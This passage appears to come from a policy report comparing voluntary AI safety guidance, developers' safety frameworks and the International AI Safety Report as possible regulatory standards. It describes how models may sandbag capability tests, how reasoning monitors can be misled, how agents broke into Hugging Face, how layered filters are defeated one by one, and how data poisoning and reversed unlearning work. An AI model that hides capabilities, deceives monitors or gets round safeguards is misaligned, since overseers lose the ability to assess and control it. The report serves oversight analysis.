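Neither report commits the Frontier Model Forum's members to anything. In September 2024, the Forum's *Membership* criteria required evidence that a company could develop or deploy frontier models, and a track record of safety. A company can meet criteria like these when it joins and later ignore the reports.

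Members of the Frontier Model Forum make their commitments in their own safety policies. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) says that every member has a published policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It acknowledges that setting thresholds for those threats is difficult. The companies themselves decide when a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards are sufficient.

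The Forum has also published six issue briefs in 2026, on subjects including monitoring models' written reasoning, incident reporting, and AI agents that use biological tools. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* came out on 3 June, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing shows that a regulator could not infer from a Forum publication that members had put the practices in place. OpenAI had no obligation to follow the brief, so the break-in is not evidence that the brief was bad.

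The Forum also has commercial uses. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have shared information through it about rivals that use the three companies' model outputs to train cheaper models, a technique called distillation. This sharing has a safety rationale, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the members' revenue. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive determines the Forum's priorities.

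### Partnership on AI's guidance

Several large technology companies founded Partnership on AI in 2016, and it has since added many members from outside industry. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (Partnership on AI, 2023) covers foundation models, the large models that companies adapt for many products. Experts from Meta, Microsoft and other companies worked on it with people from universities, civil society and policy organisations. Partnership on AI launched the guidance in London on 24 October 2023, three days before the British government published its own catalogue of practices, and the public could comment on it until January 2024.

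A developer first places its model in one of three classes. The lowest is for specialised models with a narrow purpose, and the middle one is for "advanced" models, including most of those that generate text or images. The highest is for frontier models, which significantly advance the state of the art across many kinds of task. The developer then chooses a type of release:

- **open access**, which includes publishing the weights
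- **restricted access**, through the developer's own service or another host
- **closed development**, for use inside the company
- **research release**, to demonstrate a new idea to a limited audience

Each combination has its own list of practices. HSE wants good practice to have a clearly defined scope, and this scheme defines its scope more clearly than the Forum's reports do. For a frontier model with restricted access, the developer should look for new risks during development, have outsiders test the model, monitor its use, report incidents, and set rules for retiring it. The guidance also covers matters such as environmental impact and the treatment of workers who label data, which a safety regulator could leave out.

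The practices are general. For example, a developer should monitor its model after release, but the guidance does not specify how much misuse the monitoring must detect or how quickly. An inspector could use the list to check whether a developer had left out a practice, but would need another source to judge whether the developer had carried out the others well enough.

#### A frontier model with open weights

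The guidance advises companies against publishing the weights of a frontier model at first, because nobody has enough experience of such a model to know how people will misuse it. It recommends that they begin with a staged rollout and restricted access, and consider open release only when they have gained confidence in how they manage the risks.

The Forum's account of safeguards helps explain the caution. With open models, as with stolen weights, the developer's filters, account bans and monitoring do not reach copies that run elsewhere, and users can train away the refusals. Of the Forum's five types of safeguard, only limits on the model's capabilities and help for other people's defences still offer much protection. The Forum says only that developers of open models may follow different practices.

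Publishing a model's weights is sometimes justified because it lets independent researchers study the model without the developer's permission and lets smaller companies build on it. Partnership on AI therefore allows for open release after a restricted release, but does not specify what the company must show first. An inspector could check whether a restricted release had taken place and how long it had lasted, but could not tell from the guidance whether three months without a serious incident was enough.

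A second difficulty is that "frontier" is defined relative to what other models can do. If competitors release better models while the company waits, its model drops into the "advanced" class, for which Partnership on AI does list open-release practices, even though the model can help an attacker as much as before. Waiting may still have reduced the additional risk if the competitors' models already offer the same help to anyone. But if those models are available only behind filters, the change of class is no reason to think that publishing the weights has become safer. A regulator would do better to tie the rule to particular dangerous capabilities.

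#### Updates and use

In November 2024, Partnership on AI published an expanded edition of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. This edition also covers companies that adapt models, host them or build applications with them, and it focuses on open models. Partnership on AI has published sheets of practices for frontier models with restricted release or closed development, and for advanced models with open release. It does not appear to have published a sheet for frontier models with open release.

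As of August 2026, Partnership on AI's project page, *Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, showed no posts later than November 2024. The guidance has probably not changed since then, so its advice predates the agent incidents of 2026.

There is little evidence that the guidance is used. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists it in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, under the title *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* recommended it to the EU as a model. No frontier developer appears to have published an account of how it applies the guidance to its own models, even though Meta and Microsoft helped to write it.

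### The Berkeley profile

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), hereafter "the Berkeley profile", adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for developers of large general-purpose models. According to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, the profile's eight authors include Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and Dan Hendrycks, and version 1.1 is the first annual update. No second update appears to have followed.

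Because the profile goes through NIST's framework item by item, it is long. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, members of the team pick out nine practices that they regard as the minimum. The first requires the developer to check all the others at each major decision on whether to go ahead, including decisions to invest in a new model as well as to release one. The others include:

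- identifying foreseeable misuse
- setting thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks
- attacking the model with red teams
- keeping track of important risks that nobody can yet measure

The last of these is close to HSE's approach, under which British duty-holders cannot ignore a hazard just because they have no figures for it. But developers still set their own thresholds under the Berkeley profile, so it only partly corrects the main weakness of NIST's framework.

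The Berkeley profile agrees with Partnership on AI about open weights and describes the procedure in more detail. It recommends that a developer first offer the model through a controlled service for long enough to see whether serious problems emerge, and publish the weights only once it is sufficiently confident that it can manage the risks. It also recommends the longest and deepest pre-release evaluations for the most capable models, because their dangerous abilities may take time to discover. Two separate groups have therefore recommended the same sequence, which is some evidence of the consensus that HSE looks for, though developers that prefer open release might not agree.

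The team also published a retrospective test in which it applied the profile to existing models. Such a test can show whether the questions make sense and where developers disclose too little to answer them, but not whether following the profile would have reduced a company's incidents.

The group issued a 67-page companion on AI agents in February 2026 instead of a new edition. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports the group's argument that methods designed for assessing a model alone are inadequate for agents, which make decisions and can pursue intermediate goals without a person directing each step. A regulator would need to read the two documents together, since a developer could follow the 2025 text carefully and still pay too little attention to what its agents can access.

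### Who should write the minimum

None of the three texts has legal force of its own. They differ more in what their authors know and in who controls them.

| | The Forum's reports | Partnership on AI's guidance | The Berkeley profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Members do not undertake to follow them | Voluntary, with little visible use | Voluntary, but built on an official American framework |
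| Specificity | Detailed on methods and their flaws; no performance levels | Clear about which models each practice covers; general about the practices | Detailed on procedure; the developer sets the thresholds |
| Independence | Members fund and govern the Forum | Companies shared the work with other groups | University-affiliated researchers; no company could block the text |
| Access to current models | Direct, through the members | Partial, through the companies that took part | Mostly limited to what developers disclose |

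Industry authors know more than outsiders about how safeguards work in practice. Engineers at the Forum's members see attacks on their own filters every day and know what each safeguard costs to run. A university team may recommend a test that no developer could carry out in the time available, or miss a weakness that every developer has already found. The Forum's account of how its members' safeguards fail is more candid than a critic of industry might expect, and a regulator could use it to question a company that relied on refusal training alone.

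Industries commonly write their own guidance, as with legionella, but HSE assesses the legionella guidance and can enforce the underlying duty even against businesses outside any trade body. The Forum's reports have had no such review. Its members decide what to publish, and companies outside the Forum have even less reason than members to follow the reports.

The regulation of American brokers is a closer comparison, because AI companies have taken it as a model. FINRA, a private organisation, writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can review its disciplinary decisions. FINRA's authority therefore comes largely from the state.

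In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to start their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight and provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the body was modelled on FINRA and that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce them. Without a legal duty to join or an official who can reject its rules, it would lack the parts of FINRA's arrangement that restrain the industry.

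Such a body could still improve on the Forum if it wrote actual requirements, but those requirements might suit its founders at the expense of competitors. Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, and that some people in the industry feared the body would make it harder for competitors to take part in setting standards. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, has a similar worry. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) quotes him as "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from that law while lobbying for new regulation.

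A government could reduce both risks by requiring the body to consult competitors and independent experts, and by keeping the power to reject or change its standards. Li Jia reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. The government could still approve the standards later, but by then the companies would have written them and chosen which models they cover.

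## Developers' published safety frameworks

Members of the Frontier Model Forum set out their own commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to the safeguards a developer says it will apply. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have such a framework, and the EU Code requires the same of its signatories.

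HSE's list of sources includes practice that is well defined and established across a sector, but not a single company's policy. The frameworks could therefore matter to a British regulator if enough of them require the same things.

### From threshold to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announces the policy's 2026 rewrite, describes the mechanism as a set of "if-then" commitments, an idea that the British catalogue of 2023 called responsible capability scaling. If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help a science student make a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, usually against misuse by customers and theft of the weights. Under a decision rule, the developer holds back the model or stops working on it if the safeguards are not ready.

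OpenAI has two thresholds for each danger. A model at the "High" threshold would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" threshold would pose a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The distinction is important because a rule that begins at release would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

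Much of the appeal of an if-then rule is that people who disagree about when a danger will arise can still agree in advance on what to do if it does. The rule also lets developers avoid putting heavy safeguards on models that do not need them. But if testing misses a dangerous capability, developers will not take the steps the rule requires.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that AI developers publish safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first that September, and OpenAI followed in December. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have since joined.

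The signatories promised to set out how they would assess severe risks and reduce them through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability. They also promised to define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking them. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published framework, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none.

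### What twelve frameworks share

METR compared the twelve frameworks on nine elements.

| Element | Companies that include it | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 | |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
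| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six companies have published frameworks with all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. A regulator would find considerable consensus among the largest American developers, at least on how to organise a framework.

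The frameworks agree less on the elements most likely to burden a company. All twelve include a procedure for revising the text, which is easy to promise, but four have no condition for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to try to elicit a model's full capabilities, and a developer that tests less thoroughly is less likely to find that a model has reached a threshold.

The counts also make the frameworks look more alike than they are. All twelve companies include deployment safeguards, but METR would count a framework that relied on refusal training the same as one that combined filters, account bans and human review. Eleven include security for model weights, but they do not all defend against the same kinds of attacker. A regulator could not infer from the table that developers agree on any particular filter, test or security measure.

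The frameworks also differ in the risks they cover. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, and the other, Cohere's, concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outcomes. In METR's list, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA cover manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory to the EU Code has to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have all signed the Code, so they must deal with manipulation somewhere, whether in a newer version of their frameworks or in a separate document for regulators.

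Most companies describe their thresholds in words. Microsoft says this allows flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely much more on numerical benchmarks. An inspector could easily check a benchmark score, but the link between a model's score on a biology test and harm is not well understood, unlike the link between water temperature and legionella in HSE's guidance.

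METR has an interest in the success of an idea it introduced, which is grounds for some caution about how much agreement it finds. But it quotes the frameworks at length, so readers can check its classification against the companies' wording.

### One threshold at three companies

Nearly every framework covers serious help with biological weapons, which makes it a good subject for a closer comparison. METR quotes the thresholds from Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's Version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reproduce the February 2025 wording of DeepMind's decision rule in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*.

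| Company | The model reaches the threshold if it could | What the company then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Its AI Safety Level 3 standards, intended to reduce risk to "acceptable levels" |
| OpenAI | give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Before deployment, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; during development, "appropriate" security |
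| Google DeepMind | give people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Before general release, a safety case that a company governance body finds "adequate" |

The three companies worry about roughly the same event, in which a model helps someone make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. None of their definitions gives a figure for how much help is too much. Anthropic has run trials that compare novices with and without access to a model. If novices in such a trial completed 30% of the steps with the model and 20% without it, the companies could reasonably disagree about whether the help was significant or minor.

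DeepMind's definition is the closest to a safety engineer's idea of risk, because expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. However, the definition doesn't quantify "severe".

The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's definition does not specify a comparison. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from shifting as AI spreads. If a company compared each new model only with what attackers could already get, a dangerous model might appear to add very little because rival models were dangerous too.

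The right-hand column specifies no performance level either. "Acceptable", "sufficiently" and "adequate" leave each company to judge its own safeguards. Two developers could therefore agree that their models had crossed the threshold, install filters of very different strength, and both comply with their frameworks.

Anthropic's row describes its position before a major rewrite in February 2026. Anthropic has kept revising the text since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and in August its *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

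#### A measure of the testers

Anthropic has come closer to a measurable standard in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates that accompanies the new policy. One goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks for the classifiers, or filters, that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to perform at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people who defeat the safeguards. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and declared the goal complete in October, ahead of its January 2027 target.

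A regulator could use this comparison to require every developer to show that its own testers find at least as much as a public bounty does. The requirement would become more demanding as outside attackers improved. However, Anthropic assessed its own success, and the comparison measures only how good the testers are. A developer with excellent testers would still need to know how many jailbreaks they may find before it has to hold back a model.

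### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If the company needed to meet the Level 3 standards and could not, it would pause development until it could. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic originally also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, but had removed that promise by March 2025.

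Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, removed the pledge itself and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review* gives two of the company's reasons. Anthropic had become less certain that anyone could measure capability thresholds, particularly in biology. It had also concluded that some protections need governments or several countries to act together, so it separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Both reasons have some merit. A pause that depends on a threshold is hard to apply if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed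 it, and a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a commitment to publish Risk Reports every three to six months and to have outside experts review them under certain conditions. Such reports would help an inspector, but a developer can describe a risk fully and still go ahead.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, describes the exchange that followed in autumn 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made, including aggressively filtering biological material, delaying its Mythos model and supporting SB 53. Zvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. However, they were voluntary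 choices, and Calvin's complaint is about the company's binding commitments.

Anthropic's decisions at the end of November supported Amodei's side of the argument. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that it had also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company was acting in advance to meet a higher standard. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

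Anthropic dropped a promise to pause in February, then slowed down voluntarily in November. A regulator could take the delay as evidence that it is feasible for a leading developer to wait six weeks for better safeguards, making it harder for other developers to call a similar wait impracticable. But the regulator could not rely on Anthropic to do the same next time, because a company can rewrite its framework whenever commercial pressure becomes too great, while HSE cannot relax an approved code on its own.

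### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes its safeguards depend on what rivals do. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition would be easy to meet if the rival had almost no safeguards.

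ALARP gives this reasoning some support, because it treats the benefit of a measure as the risk it removes. In the earlier uplift example, attacks killed 12 people a year with a safeguarded model and 30 with an unprotected one. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers can use that one, and close to 30 people a year will die whatever the first developer does. The first developer's filter would then save few lives, and its cost might be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

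That argument assumes that attackers can get the competitor's model and that it is just as useful to them. It also treats the competitor's conduct as fixed, although the competitor may have a similar clause and be watching the first developer. Small increases in harm can also add up. If ten companies in turn release models that each add one death a year to the harm already possible, the total rises by ten deaths a year, yet no company will have measured an increase of more than one.

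The European Commission's AI Office discussed these "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories of the Code on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* says they cover cases where a provider might change its approach to safety because competitors are deploying increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. The AI Office's position was that companies should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

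The German trade publication Digital Magazin (2026), which dates the Commission's report of the meeting to 3 August, gives a stricter account. It says that a provider pointing to a competitor must document which rival model it is comparing itself with and which checks it will still carry out, and that the AI Office could then reject this evidence. Neither of CADE's summaries includes these details, so they may be the magazine's own interpretation. Digital Magazin adds that the AI Office has not settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

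Even on the milder account, the AI Office has accepted the clauses in principle. Their effect will depend largely on which circumstances it treats as exceptional. Several companies now release highly capable models within months of one another, so a developer could almost always claim that a rival with weaker safeguards was about to overtake it. A British regulator would do better to decide for itself when a competitor's conduct had changed the risk, and to apply that decision to every developer at once.

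### Confidence in the estimates

Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, in a series of personal papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Their basic objection is that companies write as though their tests find whatever dangers are present and their lists of dangers are complete. None of the five companies stated how much remaining risk it would accept, or set out a process for estimating the total.

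They point out that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails may succeed later with better tools or further training, and a sufficiently capable one may deliberately underperform. The effect of such misses is easy to calculate. Assume a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and a test that detects the capability nine times in ten and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes as safe, the chance that it is in fact over the threshold is:

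(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If the model also hides the capability half the time, the test detects it in only 45% of cases, and the figure rises to about 12%. A company that treats both results as simply "below threshold" loses the information it most needs for a decision about catastrophic harm.

One criticism of Anthropic's policy concerns persuasion. The company committed to making a compelling case that it had not left out any threat carrying substantial risk. Yet the same policy excluded highly persuasive models from its commitments because the company did not yet understand them well enough, which does not show that the danger they pose is small.

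Companies reply that the frameworks are early attempts and that they expect to improve them. When Anthropic updated its policy a year after the first version, it said that its tests, safeguards and policies would keep evolving, and that it hoped its experience would help establish best practices. Some revisions have made the text more precise. In April 2026, after readers found parts of version 3.0 unclear, Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

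Anthropic's reports have also moved some way towards what the critics wanted. In the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment it does not know about is "very unlikely" in the models covered, and lists ways it might be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden capabilities than it believes or recognising tests more often. In their 2025 critique, the critics found almost no such discussion of unknown dangers. Zvi reports that METR questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

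"Very unlikely" is still hard to use, because one reader may take it to mean one in 20 and another one in 10,000. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, as NASA does for the chance of catastrophic failure, even if the numbers are guesses. HSE's inspectors are wary of such estimates for rare disasters and would probably not accept a guess of one in 10,000 as a reason to leave out a safeguard. A number would be more useful for exposing disagreement, since an outside expert who thought the chance was one in 50 could say so and ask for the reasoning.

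Developers can revise their frameworks, which is a fair answer to the criticism that the frameworks are crude, but it does not justify treating them as reliable. Anthropic's experience shows that revision can also remove a commitment. An early framework would need a wide margin for error until it is improved, and the company that bears the burden of that margin also decides how wide it is.

### What a regulator could recognise

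HSE does not enforce a standard merely because one careful firm has adopted it, so no single company's framework can set the minimum for the others. A framework also fails the independence test completely, because the same company writes, applies and can change it. Laws such as SB 53 can hold a developer to its published framework, which makes the framework a more reliable record of the developer's practice but does not make that practice good enough.

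The structure that the larger developers share is a better candidate. It requires a developer to test for named capabilities, have safeguards ready before a model crosses a threshold and stop if they are not ready. These steps are definite enough to write into a code, and six major companies already claim to follow them. A regulator that recognised the structure would have to set the thresholds and the required strength of the safeguards, and decide whether a model may go ahead, all of which the companies now do themselves.

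Amodei now wants a law that would transfer some of this power. As Mathur describes the proposal, companies would have to assess their risks before training or internally deploying new frontier models, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they found the risk unacceptable. Under such a law, a developer's framework would be part of its evidence to the regulator, as a factory's written safety procedures are during an HSE inspection.

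## The International AI Safety Report as a record of the state of the art

A regulator that took these decisions away from developers would need to know which safeguards exist and how well they work, preferably from someone other than the developers. The broadest survey of this kind is the International AI Safety Report ("the Safety Report"), which reviews published research on general-purpose AI. The governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 mandated it to build a shared scientific understanding of what advanced AI can do and what risks it creates.

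### Who writes it

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chaired the drafting of the EU Code, chairs the Safety Report. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team also published two shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025 because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". The *Second Key Update* (2025), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is about safeguards and risk management.

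A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Experts nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations commented on a draft. China nominated one expert, but the United States is not on the list of nominating countries. Comments also came from senior academics, civil society groups and 18 industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept.

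Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it "does not make specific policy recommendations", and its panel of nominated experts gives only technical feedback. Leaving out such recommendations probably makes it easier for experts nominated by China and the EU to work on the same text. It also means that no entry in the report is an instruction to developers.

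### Thirty-seven ways to manage risk

The 2026 edition divides risk management into four parts and lists practices under each.

| Part | Practices listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7 | Bug bounties; threat modelling, which maps how a harm could come about |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 14 | Benchmarks, red-teaming, safety cases |
| Mitigating them | 9 | Access controls, staged release, if-then commitments |
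| Governing the process | 7 | Incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers |

The lists are alphabetical, so their order doesn't reflect importance. However, many entries show whether anyone uses the practice, which the British catalogue of 2023 rarely did. For example, several developers run bug bounties, while researchers have only proposed analysing AI incidents with fishbone diagrams, an established tool for tracing the causes of accidents.

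The International AI Safety Report finds little evidence about how well these practices work in the real world, partly because companies report few incidents. It also finds no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the developer releases a model.

Two studies cited in the *Second Key Update* give reasons to doubt companies' own accounts. One found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. In the other, the OECD examined 20 organisations that had reported on their risk management under a G7 scheme. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls made a difference.

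### Seventeen technical safeguards

Bengio and colleagues sort technical safeguards into those that make the model itself safer, those that monitor and control it in use, and those that help people trace models and their output afterwards. They list 17 in total, including these nine:

| Group | Safeguard | Benefit | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer models | Filtering the training data | Can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, even if its weights are public | Filters make mistakes and are hard to apply to huge datasets |
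| | Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist known attacks | Effective against misuse | New attacks still succeed |
| | Unlearning | Targets specific dangerous knowledge | Often fragile, and can affect other abilities |
| | Interpretability and mathematical verification | Could give stronger assurance of safety | Rests on assumptions, and rarely competitive in practice |
| Monitoring and control | Filters on requests and answers | "Very effective" against accidents and misuse | Need extra computing power, and some attacks beat them |
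| | Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Effective at revealing flaws in how it reasons | Can be unreliable, and a model trained to produce innocent-looking reasoning may learn to mislead |
| | Human approval | Essential in some safety-critical uses | People are slow and trust the system too much |
| | Sandboxing | Effective at limiting the harm an agent can do | Stops the agent from doing some useful tasks |
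| Tracing | Watermarks and metadata | Help to identify AI-generated material | People can forge or remove them |

Most of these judgements include no numbers, so an assessor who reads that filters are "very effective" cannot tell whether a filter that skilled testers beat once in every 200 attempts is a good one.

An asterisk marks any reference that an AI company published, and any preprint with at least half of its authors at such companies, which helps a regulator see where the evidence comes from. Company research supplies the evidence that monitoring written reasoning works, and also most of the evidence that it can fail. A regulator therefore should not assume that company research is always favourable, but it would still want someone else to repeat the work.

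### The figures and where they come from

The most useful figure concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. According to results reported by developers, attackers who had ten attempts at a new model succeeded about half the time, and the rate had fallen since 2024. The figure comes from a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues take from an Anthropic document. The study used crowd-sourcing to collect more than 60,000 successful attacks.

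The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate. If attempts were independent, the chance of success on any one of them would be:

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%, or about one in 15

With 30 attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, if attempts were independent. Real attempts are not, so this is only a rough guide. A regulator could still set a limit in this form, such as how often a specified team may succeed within ten attempts, and have someone other than the developer run the test.

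The International AI Safety Report also describes two attacks that need little data. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt, and some research suggests this holds for models of any size. Training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning in a model with public weights. Filtering dangerous topics out of the training data appears to be harder to reverse than unlearning.

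The finding on unlearning could affect which safeguards a regulator chooses. HSE prefers on principle to remove a hazard at source, and the research gives a practical reason to prefer filtering training data to unlearning if a developer plans to publish the weights. But filtering seems to work better for broad subjects, such as the biology behind weapons, than for narrow behaviours, such as producing offensive text.

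### Several imperfect layers

Bengio and colleagues describe defence-in-depth, in which several independent layers protect against the same harm because every safeguard has weaknesses. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so a threat that gets through one slice is likely to be stopped by another. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing similarly reduce infection together, although none is perfect. Some layers are outside the AI company. For instance, controls on laboratory materials could stop a biological attack after every safeguard on the model had failed.

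Layers help less against attackers who can work on them one at a time. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer defeated several layers together. Suppose a service has three filters, and each lets through one harmful request in ten. An attacker who has to beat all three at once by luck needs about 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can tell which filter blocked the request, and can reuse the trick that beat the first while working on the second, the average falls to:

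10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts

An assessor would therefore have to find out what an attacker can learn from a refusal, as well as how many filters there are.

### What one entry tells an assessor

Adversarial training is a good test of the Safety Report's usefulness because the report covers it in more detail than most safeguards. Developers invent attacks that make a model misbehave, then train it to handle them properly. They do this for nearly all of the most advanced models. The main weakness is that developers need examples of an attack before they can train against it, so they are always catching up. Models are also more likely to behave harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data.

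An assessor could conclude from this that adversarial training is feasible for a frontier developer, and could ask any developer that did not use it to explain why. The assessor would also know to test the model in less common languages and with attacks invented after it was trained.

The entry would not settle whether the developer had done enough, because a widely used technique can still be inadequate. It also does not specify how many attacks the training should include, how many the model must then resist, or what the work costs, so an assessor could not use it to decide whether the cost of more training would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

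The same kind of reading favours the developer on interpretability. Bengio and colleagues report that interpretability and formal verification have had little use in commercial systems so far, and that experts disagree about how promising they are. A developer that left them out would be in line with the rest of the industry, and the regulator would need evidence from other sources to argue that the developer should use them.

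### Science and the code that relies on it

HSE's legionella guidance shows how a regulator can build on science. Biologists can establish the temperatures at which the bacteria multiply and die, but cannot conclude from this alone that a hotel should check its hot water cylinder every month. HSE had to weigh the risk against the cost and practicality of the checks, and it consulted the people who would carry them out.

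The Safety Report could fill the biologists' role for AI, because it records what researchers know and leaves rules to those with the power to make them. But the science it summarises is much less settled than the science of legionella. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A regulator could therefore take a list of safeguards and their weaknesses from the Safety Report, but not a numerical threshold like the temperature that kills legionella.

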